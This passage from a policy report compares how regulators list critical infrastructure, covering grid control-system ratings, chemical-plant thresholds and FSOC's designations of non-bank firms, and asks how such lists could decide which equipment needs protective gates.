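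That recommendation led to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). The new standard requires utilities to authenticate remote users before they reach low-impact systems, protect those users' login details in transit, and detect malicious communications. It applies to about 1,673 American companies, and FERC estimates that it will cost each of the 406 small ones roughly $34,000. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that detecting an intruder does little good unless the utility also has to respond. FERC replied that utilities already need incident-response plans, and declined to add requirements or order another study.

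Giving every site basic protection makes sense when the protection is this cheap. Gates cost far more to install, and there are millions of devices, so putting a gate on every one would not work.

NERC dropped its planned change in 2021, but CIP-002-8 contains a similar threshold for control centres, based on the lines they operate. NERC supported it with a field test of 22 companies above and below the threshold, which found no effect on the grid serious enough to justify a medium rating. FERC's account of the test mentions no scenario in which an attacker took over several of those control centres at once. NERC (2023) proposed a way to include coordinated attacks in transmission planning, and Utility Dive quoted NERC as admitting that the industry did not generally study how such attacks would affect reliability.

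An attack of this kind took place in Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, describes destructive attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with local grid operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska (2026) later disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power plant that month.

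The Polish case supports both sides of the argument about small sites. One attacker damaged equipment at thirty sites in a day, a risk that site-by-site ratings do not take into account. But CERT Polska reports that the grid would have remained stable even if all thirty farms had stopped generating, so an attacker would have to disable more sites of that size to threaten it.

Fifteen North American solar farms of 100 MW each would together have the 1,500 MW that meets CIP-002's criterion for a single plant, but the criterion would not apply because they are in different places. If one company runs them all from a control centre, CIP-002 still covers their combined capacity, because a separate criterion gives that centre a medium rating. If fifteen companies own them and all rely on the same manufacturer for software updates, every site rates low, and CIP-002 does not apply to the manufacturer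 because it is not a utility.

The problem is greater with equipment in homes. A quarter of a million car chargers drawing 7 kW each use 1,750 MW. A faulty or hostile update could switch them all off at once, yet CIP-002 covers none of them because they are neither power stations nor part of the high-voltage network. Limiting how many chargers the manufacturer's server can switch in a minute would be more practical than putting a gate on each charger, but the standard has no category that would include the server.

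### Release, theft and sabotage at chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began with substances instead of machines. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security published a list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest" and a threshold quantity for each. The department classified the chemicals by what an attacker might do with them, and many fell into more than one category.

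| Hazard | What the department feared | Examples of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Release | An explosion, fire or toxic cloud at the site | 2,500 pounds of chlorine; 60,000 pounds of propane |
| Theft or diversion | Someone taking the chemical, or obtaining it by deception, to make a weapon elsewhere | 500 pounds of chlorine; 100 grams in total of certain chemical-weapon agents |
| Sabotage or contamination | Someone tampering with a shipment so that it later harms people, for example by giving off toxic gas on contact with water | Any shipment large enough to need a hazard placard |

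Chlorine shows why the headings need different thresholds. A release endangers mainly people near the site, but a thief can take a cylinder to a crowded building, so theft is dangerous at smaller quantities. For theft, sites counted only chemicals in packaging suitable for transport. A site with twelve 150-pound cylinders of chlorine (1,800 pounds) was above the theft threshold but below the release threshold. A site with the same amount in a fixed tank was below both.

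A site that reached any threshold had 60 days to send the department a screening return, called a Top-Screen, with details of its chemicals and location. The department then decided whether the site was high risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers based on the possible consequences, the site's vulnerability and the threat of attack. Tier 1 was the most dangerous. High-risk sites had to assess their weaknesses and follow a security plan, which included protecting the computers that controlled their processes. By 2023, more than 40,000 sites had submitted returns, and about 3,200 were rated high risk.

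Under CFATS, owners answered a simple question and officials made the harder judgement, which the early grid standard had left to utilities. But CFATS still depended on owners to come forward. In April 2013, a fire and explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed fifteen people. The depot held far more ammonium nitrate than the 2,000-pound threshold for fertiliser, but it had never sent in a return, and the department did not know that it should have been in the programme.

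The theft heading covers misuse more clearly than any other rule described so far. A supplier was listed under it because a customer with forged papers could use the product to cause harm, even if nothing went wrong at the supplier's own site.

The headings also help engineers find the right actuator. For a release hazard, an engineer would look at the valves and pressure controls on the tank. For theft, the important command may be the one that approves an order or unlocks a store, and a gate on the tank's valve would not help. CFATS listed sites, so owners still had to identify the equipment.

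Like CIP-002, CFATS could miss small quantities that added up to a large one. Ten sites with 450 pounds of chlorine each, stored in cylinders, would hold 4,500 pounds in total, but none would have to report it. The law also exempted public waterworks and sewage plants, along with most nuclear sites, military sites and facilities covered by port-security law. Some waterworks keep large amounts of chlorine to disinfect the supply, so the exemption excluded sites that would have qualified on quantity alone.

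### Hazards that quantity does not measure

A 100 MW hydroelectric station is small relative to the grid, but if it sits below a large reservoir, a command to open the spillway gates could flood a town. CIP-002 would rate the station's turbine controls low because of its output. It might not cover the spillway controls at all, since opening the gates need not affect the electricity supply within 15 minutes. Dam-safety rules may address the danger, but the megawatt threshold does not reflect it. The grid standard does take misuse into account, but it measures only harm to the grid.

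The weight of a chemical on site is a more direct measure of potential harm, because more chlorine can poison more people, but it is a poor measure of what someone controlling the plant could make it do. Some plants make a toxic gas and use it up immediately, so they never hold much. This is good practice because less can escape in an accident, but the quantity on site does not show how much gas the plant could make in a day. A reactor processing ingredients that are not on the list can also overheat and explode if someone turns off the cooling. Two plants with identical stocks could differ greatly in this risk, depending on whether an independent device shuts the reactor down when it gets too hot.

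Quantity thresholds work best when the hazard is proportional to the amount and the substance is already known. A threshold in pounds cannot identify a machine that makes a substance that is dangerous even in tiny amounts, and a list of named chemicals cannot include a toxin that nobody has designed yet.

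## How lobbying, lawsuits and avoidance change the lists

Companies often resist being put on a list that brings costly duties. They can sue, lobby for different criteria, or change their business until they no longer meet the criteria. All four of the non-bank financial companies that FSOC designated in 2013 and 2014 resisted, and by October 2018 none was still designated. When a listing brings money or privileges instead, companies and local governments have a reason to ask for it.

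The designated companies complained about the cost and about competitors that escaped the same rules. Prudential put its extra compliance costs at $135 million a year, according to *The Last SIFI*, an essay by the legal scholar Jeremy Kress that criticises FSOC for removing the company from its list. The cost was about 0.016 per cent of Prudential's $832 billion in assets. Profit would be a better guide to what the company could afford, but the figures suggest that companies can resist a duty even when it doesn't threaten their survival.

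### Why MetLife won in court

FSOC told the insurer MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review. Staff then met the company's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC designated MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, ordered FSOC to rescind the designation.

The Dodd-Frank Act limited Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, to asking whether FSOC's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", so she did not decide whether MetLife's failure would endanger the economy. Under that test, a court normally defers to an agency that has examined the evidence and explained its decision, but the agency cannot abandon its own published rules without saying so. Collyer found that FSOC had done this with two of its rules.

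FSOC's 2012 guidance grouped the factors in the Act into six categories. FSOC would use size, substitutability and interconnectedness to judge how much damage a company's distress would do. It would use leverage, mismatches between short-term debts and long-term assets, and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. When FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six categories to judge the damage and refused to assess how likely distress was. It told the court that such an assessment would set a "falsely precise" threshold. Collyer held that an agency may change its approach if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing.

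Under the guidance, a company's distress also had to impair the financial system severely enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. Collyer found that FSOC had added up other firms' exposures to MetLife without estimating what those firms would lose. It had also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral.

A lender's loss can be much smaller than its exposure. Suppose a bank has lent an insurer $10 billion and holds $9 billion of bonds that the insurer pledged as collateral. The bank's exposure is $10 billion, but if the insurer defaults and repays nothing, the bank can sell the bonds and lose only $1 billion. FSOC answered that such sales would push down bond prices and hurt other investors. If prices fell by 20 per cent, the bonds would fetch $7.2 billion and the bank would lose $2.8 billion. FSOC was right that collateral does not remove the danger, but it had not estimated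 how far prices would fall or who would suffer.

Collyer's last objection was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Act does not mention this cost, but it requires FSOC to consider any other "risk-related" factors it finds appropriate. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that an environmental regulator could not ignore cost when it decided whether a rule was "appropriate", and Collyer applied the same reasoning to FSOC. She treated cost as related to risk because billions of dollars of new expenses might make MetLife more likely to get into financial trouble, an argument FSOC had never answered. She also rejected FSOC's argument that it was too early to count the costs because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards for designated insurers.

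#### Replies to the ruling

Before the ruling, law professors argued in *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015) that Congress wanted courts to be highly deferential, and that FSOC's decision easily met the standard. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew later objected that the court had imposed new requirements on FSOC, including a formal cost-benefit analysis. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2016) replied that FSOC had imposed the vulnerability test on itself, and that nobody could predict what agencies would do if they could disregard their own rules.

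That reply is convincing on the vulnerability test, which FSOC had published nearly two years before it told MetLife about the review. It is less convincing on cost, because neither the Act nor the 2012 guidance required FSOC to weigh the cost to the company. No higher court settled the question, because FSOC dropped its appeal in January 2018, after President Trump's appointees had taken control. Law360's *MetLife Deal Could Imperil Future SIFI Designations* reports that the administration also agreed to include cost-benefit and other analyses in future designations.

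A regulator that lists equipment should expect similar lawsuits, so it needs criteria that it can show a machine meets. If a rule covers any valve whose misuse "could cause catastrophic loss of life", the owner can dispute the wind speed, the number of people nearby and how quickly they would leave. With a rule that covers any valve able to release more than a tonne of chlorine in ten minutes on a remote command, an engineer can test whether a valve qualifies. Legislators would still argue about whether a tonne is the right amount, but they could have that argument once, before anyone applied the rule to a particular plant.

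Collyer also wrote that counting connections between firms would have suited the Act's activities standard, under which a company can be a threat because of what it does. FSOC had relied on the distress standard, so it had to explain how MetLife's distress would lead to serious economic damage. A rule for gates would be easier to defend if it resembled the activities standard, because the regulator would not have to show that anything at the plant was likely to fail.

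### How the other designations ended

MetLife was the only one of the four companies to leave the list through a lawsuit. FSOC voted to remove the other three, and each decision relied less than the one before on changes at the company.

| Company | Change after designation | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | Assets fell by more than 50 per cent | Unanimous FSOC vote, June 2016 |
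| MetLife | Shrank by nearly 20 per cent | Court ruling, March 2016; FSOC dropped its appeal in January 2018 |
| AIG | Shrank by about 10 per cent | Divided FSOC vote, September 2017 |
| Prudential | Assets grew by 17 per cent | FSOC decision, October 2018 |

#### AIG and the missing vote

AIG's removal depended on whether to count a member who did not vote. Removing a designation takes two-thirds of the voting members "then serving", including the chair. Six members voted to remove AIG and three voted against. The tenth, Jay Clayton of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had recused himself. Six votes are exactly two-thirds of nine members but only 60 per cent of ten.

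The Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, chaired FSOC and argued that a recused member was not "then serving". Other members asked for more time and then for a vote on his interpretation. According to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2017), it passed a week later by six votes to three, and he declared AIG's designation rescinded. FSOC normally needs only a simple majority for a resolution, so a group too small to remove AIG if the recused member counted could vote not to count that member.

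The members also disagreed about AIG itself. Business Insurance's *Competitive impact, financial market stability debated in AIG SIFI designation* (2017) quotes a dissenter who thought AIG was still so large and complex that it would be very hard to wind up in a crisis. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, replied that AIG had long ago stopped being a threat and that the dissenters were using procedural objections to keep it on the list.

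A supermajority requirement is meant to protect a list from small shifts in opinion, but AIG's case shows that this protection depends on the rules for counting votes. Legislators who set up a body to decide on gates could settle those rules by stating in the statute whether recused members and empty seats count.

#### Prudential's removal

FSOC removed Prudential from the list even though the company had grown. Kress reports that between designation and removal, its securities lending rose by 13 per cent, its derivatives by 37 per cent and its repurchase agreements (short-term borrowing against securities) by 45 per cent. FSOC concluded that the 2013 council had overestimated how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis, and therefore how many assets Prudential would have to sell, without claiming that the company had become smaller or simpler.

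FSOC based the new estimate on three sources: customers' withdrawals from AIG during the financial crisis, withdrawals from several insurers that failed in the early 1990s, and a credit rating agency's model. Kress objects to all three. The government rescued AIG with $85 billion, which probably reassured its customers. The insurers that failed in the 1990s were small, and financial markets were calm at the time. FSOC acknowledged that the rating agency's analysts had not cited the data behind their assumptions. Kress also accuses FSOC of inconsistency, because it cited a well-known academic measure of systemic risk in AIG's favour but dismissed the same measure when Prudential scored badly on it.

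Kress argues that the removal was unlawful for much the same reason that MetLife's designation was. FSOC had promised that its yearly reviews would focus on material changes at the company or in its markets, but here it changed its view of the original evidence. This criticism of the procedure is fair, but if the 2013 estimate was wrong, a rule that stopped FSOC from correcting it would keep a company on the list by mistake. Some analysts thought insurers should never have been designated. American Action Forum's *Systemic Risk Regulation Misguided Case Insurance SIFIs* found no compelling evidence that any life insurer threatened the country's financial stability.

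Kress also infers that Prudential chose to wait until officials who disliked regulation controlled FSOC. The timing fits, but it does not show that Prudential planned this or influenced the new members, who may simply have shared its view. GE Capital's case is much clearer because its parent company announced in advance that it wanted the designation removed.

The Act lets a designated company challenge its designation in court, but that provision gives no such right to anyone who thinks FSOC wrongly removed a company or failed to designate one. FSOC therefore had more reason to fear a lawsuit over MetLife's designation than over Prudential's removal. The same imbalance would be dangerous in a list of gates, because the people who live near a chemical plant may have the most to lose if equipment is left off the list. One remedy would be to let them, or an independent safety body, demand written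 reasons for an omission and appeal against it.

### How FSOC's criteria changed with each administration

FSOC has also rewritten its guidance for deciding which companies to designate. It adopted new versions in 2019 and 2023 and proposed another in March 2026, each time after the presidency changed parties.

| Guidance | Tries to deal with activities before companies | Requires a cost-benefit test | Assesses the likelihood of distress | Harm that counts as a "threat" |
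|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | No | Disputed in the MetLife case | "significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | "severe damage" to the economy |

FSOC describes "severe damage", in the last column, as a higher threshold than the one it used in 2023. For example, if a company's failure made loans harder to get for six months without causing a deep recession, FSOC could more easily call that a threat under the 2023 wording than under the proposed one.

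The 2026 proposal also gives companies a new way to avoid designation, which the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) calls an "off-ramp". After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to reduce the danger, and would generally expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days. For example, a lender that relied too heavily on overnight borrowing might replace some of it with five-year debt, and FSOC could then drop the case.

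The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) expects the proposal to reduce unnecessary costs and to stop regulation from favouring one competitor over another. It concedes that the extra steps may delay action against a threat that designation would have handled better. Kress (2019) told the Senate that gaps in areas such as insurance, hedge funds and financial technology would undermine an activities-first approach, because FSOC depends on other regulators to write rules for activities. FSOC could still designate a company, which partly meets this objection, but only after the other steps.

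Two smaller changes affect how well the criteria fit harm from misuse. FSOC would recognise that risks can come from the deliberate acts of governments or other groups, as well as from accidents and economic trends. This would help it consider an attack carried out through a healthy firm's trading system. But FSOC would also delete "destabilizing activities", a term it considers unclear and circular, from its list of common vulnerabilities. An official worried about a solvent firm that could disrupt a market would then lose the heading that best fits the case.

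#### What the evidence shows about influence

MetLife's lawsuit is the best evidence that a company affected the criteria. A court ruled in its favour on the likelihood of distress and on cost, the government agreed to analyse both in future, and the 2019 guidance required it. But the officials who settled the case might have changed the guidance anyway. Kress notes that the Treasury had already announced in November 2017, before the agreement with MetLife, that FSOC would effectively stop relying on designation. The change lasted only until 2023, when FSOC dropped both requirements.

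The evidence of influence on the 2026 proposal is weaker. Trade associations wrote to the Treasury about the guidance in July 2025, eight months before the proposal, in a letter linked from the comment that the Joint Trades Coalition (2026) filed in May. But the proposal follows the 2019 guidance so closely that officials could have written it without outside help. Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the investment fund industry, welcomed the proposal on the day FSOC released it and reported that the council's vote was unanimous. This approval shows that the industry expects to benefit, but it doesn't show that the industry caused the change.

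FSOC had not finished the new guidance by 30 July 2026, when the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) appeared. The auditors found that the committee responsible for designations had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation in those years. Other committees continued to monitor risks, and the auditors did not criticize this arrangement. They suggested changing the charter so that the committee meets only when a company is under in-depth review.

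The list therefore stayed empty under the strict 2019 guidance and for at least the first eight months of the looser 2023 guidance. Either no company deserved designation, or FSOC was reluctant to use its power whatever the guidance allowed. An empty list can still influence companies if they believe FSOC might add them. Money and Banking's *FSOC and Systemic Risk* (2017) argued that both the MetLife ruling and the Treasury's 2017 approach had weakened this deterrent by making designation less likely.

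Such swings would be harder to manage with physical equipment. If one administration required gates on 5,000 valves and the next dropped the requirement, owners who had complied promptly would have wasted money that slower owners kept. After one such reversal, many owners would wait for the next election before installing anything. A legislature could reduce this problem by putting the main thresholds in a statute, so that officials could not change them by rewriting guidance.

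### Changing the business to leave the list

GE Capital got off the list by substantially changing its business. When FSOC designated it, partly because of its short-term borrowing, it owed $43 billion in commercial paper, short-term loans that investors can decline to renew. No company was a larger participant in the US commercial paper market. If GE Capital had failed to repay the money market funds that lent to it, savers might have rushed to withdraw from those funds, and banks that also borrowed from them might have run short of cash.

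In April 2015, GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital's assets and work with regulators to "de-designate" the subsidiary. It expected the plan to result in about $16 billion of after-tax charges in the first quarter of that year, roughly $12 billion of them non-cash. By the time of the June 2016 vote to rescind the designation, GE Capital had more than halved its assets and moved away from short-term funding, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016). It no longer owned an American bank or lent to American consumers. FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* reports that Lew called designation "a two-way process".

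Designation was clearly one reason for the sales, because GE said so. GE also wanted to become a simpler industrial company, so it might have sold some of these businesses anyway. FSOC still got much of what it wanted, because the smaller company would do less damage if it failed and didn't need such close supervision. But buyers took over many of the loans, so part of the risk moved to other firms.

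Companies can also change their activities just enough to escape a rule while leaving most of the danger in place. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) argues that this is easier under rules for activities than under company-wide supervision. If a rule restricts loans of up to seven days, for example, a fund can borrow for eight. A supervisor with authority over the whole fund could object to both. Money and Banking agreed that activity rules would not be enough for firms that can hide risks off their balance sheets, but thought they would leave less room for avoidance than a list of companies alone. On this evidence, a regulator needs both approaches if money and contracts can move easily.

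Machines are harder to disguise than loans, but companies can still change them to avoid stricter rules. A power company can split a plant's control system to get a lower rating under the grid standard. The manufacturer of a DNA synthesiser might use software to hold the machine just below a regulated capacity and let customers unlock the rest after delivery. Regulators could cover this machine by basing the threshold on what the hardware can do rather than on its settings at the time of sale.

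An off-ramp would work well for gates if owners could take it only by removing the hazard. Suppose a regulator tells a waterworks that a remotely controlled pump could add too much chlorine to the water supply. The operator could install a gate or, within 180 days, fit a smaller pump that cannot deliver a dangerous dose. The smaller pump may be cheaper and more reliable than the gate. If the operator instead unplugged the pump's network cable, the regulator would need to inspect the site again, because an engineer could reconnect the cable in a minute.

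### When companies want to be listed

Some lists attract applicants because being listed brings benefits. Security grants encouraged states to nominate borderline assets, and employers claimed exemptions from pandemic closures under CISA's guidelines. In both cases, other officials had tied the benefit to the list, though the list's original purpose did not require it.

A company may describe the same business differently depending on whether a classification helps or hurts it. FSOC can designate a company only if at least 85 per cent of its revenues come from financial activities or at least 85 per cent of its assets are related to them. MetLife argued in court that its foreign business did not count as financial, which would have put it below 85 per cent on both measures. But in 2000, when it wanted the Federal Reserve to register it as a financial holding company, it had certified that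 the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business. Collyer rejected the court argument and found MetLife eligible for designation.

Similarly, the owner of a DNA synthesiser might describe the machine as highly capable if gated machines qualified for a subsidy, but emphasise its limits if the owner had to pay for the gate. Regulators could check for this by comparing what owners write in grant applications, sales brochures and safety returns.

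### Pressures on a list of equipment that needs gates

A list of equipment that needs gates would probably attract more resistance than requests to join, because owners would pay for the gates while most of the benefit went to other people. If 2,000 machines each needed a $300,000 gate, their owners would pay $600 million in total, equivalent to $2 per person in a population of 300 million. Few people would write to a regulator over $2 or a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, but an owner of ten machines would have $3 million at stake and good reason to hire a lawyer.

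Regulators may not have enough staff to answer those lawyers. FSOC's office at the Treasury budgeted for 14 full-time employees in fiscal year 2018, although it also borrows staff from other agencies. Reviewing thousands of machines individually, each with an exchange like MetLife's, would overwhelm an office of that size. This is another reason to use criteria that an engineer can check quickly.

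Some businesses would support a broad list. Companies that make gates would want it to cover more equipment, and could call the expansion a safety measure even where the equipment was harmless. Large manufacturers might welcome a duty that their smaller competitors could not afford. If the law protected owners of gated machines from lawsuits after an accident, some would ask to be listed for that reason alone, including those whose machines were least likely to hurt anyone. A legislature could discourage such requests by keeping owners liable for accidents and by requiring anyone who proposes an addition to disclose whether they sell gates for it.

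## How often the lists are updated and what happens between reviews

Any list of equipment starts to go out of date when someone builds a new machine or connects an old one to the internet. Regulators can respond by reapplying their existing criteria to update the list, or by changing the criteria. The two can happen at very different speeds. The Financial Stability Board publishes a new list of global banks every November, but the Basel Committee still uses a cut-off based on data from the end of 2012.

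| List | When officials review it | Latest change | How something new gets on between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | Congress ordered a review in 2021 | NSM-22 kept all sixteen in April 2024 | The president issues a new directive |
| US priority assets | Every year | 1,404 assets in May 2021 | States nominate assets and federal staff decide |
| NIS2 organisations | At least every two years | First lists due in April 2025 | Companies grow past the size limits, or governments add small ones |
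| EU critical entities | At least every four years | First lists due in July 2026 | Governments identify more |
| Global banks | Every November | Same 29 banks in November 2026 | Supervisors use their judgement, in rare cases |
| US non-bank SIFIs | Every year, for designated firms | The last firm left in October 2018 | FSOC votes, normally after a long review |
| Grid control systems | When NERC drafts new criteria | FERC approved CIP-002-8 in March 2026 | Utilities rate new equipment under the existing criteria |
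| Chemicals of interest | No binding reviews since the programme lapsed | Lapsed in July 2023 | Congress would have to revive the programme |

Some lists can add new members without an official choosing them. A cloud provider that grows from 40 staff to 60 comes under NIS2, and a utility that builds a 500 kV substation has to rate its control systems as medium impact. But this works only for the kinds of organisation or equipment that the drafters thought of. Data centres, for example, were not covered across the EU until 2022.

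An agency that already has the necessary powers can act much faster. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Transportation Security Administration had authority over pipelines for years but preferred voluntary cooperation. After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, it issued binding directives that required operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments. An agency could do the same for DNA synthesisers only if a legislature had already given it power over them.

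### Reviews that run late

President Obama issued his directive on critical infrastructure in February 2013, and President Biden replaced it with NSM-22 just over eleven years later. Space companies had set up their own centre for sharing threat information in 2019, and members of two successive Congresses had introduced bills to make space a critical sector, but NSM-22 still left it out. The EU had included space in NIS2 in 2022.

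The delay probably did little harm, because a sector label carries few duties. Stability also has some value. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, which Congress has never replaced, gives companies some predictability. Delay could do more harm if the list required gates, because a dangerous machine could operate without one until the late review was finished.

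European governments had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and many missed the deadline. NIS2 is a directive, which generally binds governments rather than companies, so a company that met the size rule might have no new duties until its country passed a law.

Old criteria can stay in use for some time after regulators approve new ones. FERC approved CIP-002-8 in March 2026, but GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), an inventory from that July, still lists CIP-002-5.1a as the grid standard. That standard belongs to the fifth version, which FERC approved in 2013.

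CISA has repeatedly missed its target dates for finishing the American rule on reporting cyber incidents. Congress gave it until October 2025, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026). CISA later aimed for May 2026, but canceled public meetings planned for March and April because government funding lapsed. It moved the meetings to June and its target to September, then missed that target too.

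Disasters often prompt officials to change their priorities before the next scheduled review. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush asked Congress for $2.6 billion to protect critical infrastructure in fiscal year 2002. For 2004, he asked for $12.2 billion. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials paid more attention to weather, human error and equipment failure. Reacting to disasters can correct an oversight, but it would be a poor way to choose equipment for gates, because a gate might have prevented the first disaster.

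### Authority that expires

Congress let CFATS, the programme for chemical plants, lapse in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but opposition in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill.

CISA could then only encourage sites to keep their security measures. It offered free assessments and training through a voluntary programme called ChemLock, and its inspectors became advisers. In its budget proposal for fiscal year 2026, the agency planned to phase out those inspectors and the chemical security programme. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described CFATS as lapsed.

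The lapse froze the list of high-risk sites. It also meant that a company that began storing large amounts of chlorine in 2024 had no duty under CFATS to tell the government, so officials relying on the old filings would know less each year about where the chemicals were.

A separate law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats also expired, at the end of September 2025. Members of Congress had introduced bills to renew it until 2035, but an attempt to pass one in the Senate by unanimous consent failed in October. Congress revived the law temporarily in November and then extended it through fiscal year 2026.

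Expiry dates are useful because they make legislators reconsider programmes that may have become wasteful. The problem with CFATS was that its duties ended when legislators failed to act. A law on gates could set a date for a renewal vote but keep the duties in force until the legislature repealed them. Otherwise, a single blocked motion could allow every owner to switch off a working gate.

### Committees that do not meet

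FSOC's designations committee missed about eighteen quarterly meetings between December 2019 and July 2024, on the grounds that no company was up for designation.

That is reasonable if someone else is looking for dangerous companies. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight accepted that other committees were doing so, based partly on a questionnaire in which FSOC's member agencies said they could manage without the designations committee. Those agencies run the system they were assessing, so their answers are fairly weak evidence that it works.

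The lack of designations also makes it unclear whether FSOC examined a dangerous company and decided against designating it, or never noticed the company. A body in charge of gates could avoid this uncertainty by publishing a yearly list of the types of equipment it considered and left out, with its reasons. That would be more useful than meeting every quarter with nothing to discuss.

The audit was slow too. The inspectors general formed their working group in March 2024, partly to judge whether FSOC's 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats. By the time they reported in July 2026, FSOC had proposed new guidance, so they declined to assess the old version.

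FSOC's committee has stood idle, and officials told GAO that a forum where U.S. federal regulators discussed their overlapping cybersecurity rules had been inactive since late 2024.

### What has changed in the United States since 2025

On 13 March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Since 2006, this legal framework had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses confidentially by exempting many of their meetings from a law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public. The department also ended its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, one of several advisory bodies under the same framework.

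The sector councils could continue, but companies had lost their assurance of confidentiality. That loss matters for any list of dangerous equipment because officials often depend on owners to tell them what the equipment can do. If a manufacturer discovers that one login can open valves at 200 plants, it may hesitate to describe the problem at a meeting when competitors or an attacker could read the records.

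By July 2026, more than fifteen months after the old arrangement ended, CISA had set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI. Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reported that the old arrangement's end had caused a backlash among experts and infrastructure operators. ANCHOR-CI can run for an initial two years, after which the Secretary of Homeland Security may extend it, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. Without an extension, it would expire in 2028.

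Five days after the department ended CIPAC, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which gives states, local governments and individuals a larger part in preparing for disasters. The order required the National Security Adviser to review federal infrastructure policies, including NSM-22, within 180 days, or by mid-September 2025.

#### Whether NSM-22 still stands

NSM-22 appears to remain formally in force, but the government has largely stopped acting on it. GAO found that the review was still under way in June 2026, about nine months after the deadline, and that the memorandum was no longer on the White House's public website. CISA officials told GAO that the executive branch had paused activities associated with NSM-22 after the president signed the order. Bureaucracy Times quotes a later GAO report, from September, that described the memorandum as still under review in August.

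GAO did not report that the president had revoked NSM-22, and in July 2026 it still counted sixteen critical sectors. The pause has a greater practical effect on newer work that depended on the memorandum. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to issue a national plan for managing infrastructure risks by April 2025, a month after the pause began. The pause probably also affected the list of Systemically Important Entities, since NSM-22 required that list.

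#### A register of risks

The Trump administration's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) argues that agencies have got as much as they can from the "all-hazards" approach, which means preparing for many kinds of emergency together, from storms to cyberattacks. The administration wants to concentrate on the risks where spending would achieve most, and plans a National Risk Register to help identify them. Executive Order 14239 put the National Security Adviser in charge of the register, in coordination with the White House budget director, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO aims to streamline critical infrastructure resilience*.

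A register of risks could suit gates better than a list of companies. If it had an entry for poisoning a city's water supply, engineers could work back to the pumps and valves that might cause it. The executive order called for the register within 240 days, by mid-November 2025, but the June 2026 strategy still described it as a plan and gave no criteria or new date for it.

The White House also wants officials to use realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", which is understandable because an earlier national database included a petting zoo. But depending on who decides what is realistic, officials could leave out of the register an attack that nobody has yet carried out, such as an AI misusing equipment at hundreds of plants at once.

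CISA published its own strategy, *CISA 2030*, on 26 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that the agency will help develop the register and concentrate on infrastructure whose disruption would have the most severe consequences. That criterion is again mainly a test of loss harm. CISA has 60 days to begin reviewing its services, 180 days (until late April 2027) to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy, and a year to report on progress.

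CISA's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). However, superintelligence is among the new technologies that CISA intends to help secure (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure*).

### How far AI could advance between reviews

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete in half their attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, starting from one hour.

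| Time between reviews | Number of doublings | Length of task at the next review |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 8 hours |
| Two years, as under NIS2 | 6 | 64 hours |
| Four years, as for EU critical entities | 12 | 4,096 hours |

The last figure is about two years of full-time work. If the length doubled every seven months instead, it would reach about 11 hours after two years and 116 hours after four. The comparison is therefore sensitive to the assumed rate, and nobody can be confident that rate will hold for four years.

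METR's measure is also an imperfect guide to danger. Most of the tasks involve software, so they do not test how well an AI could grow a virus or wreck a turbine. A success rate of one half is too low for the operator of a power station to rely on, but it might be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

### Why physical criteria last longer

The CFATS threshold of 2,500 pounds for a chlorine release dates from 2007, and the gas is just as dangerous today. But AI can quickly change how many people are able to carry out an attack and how much time and skill they need.

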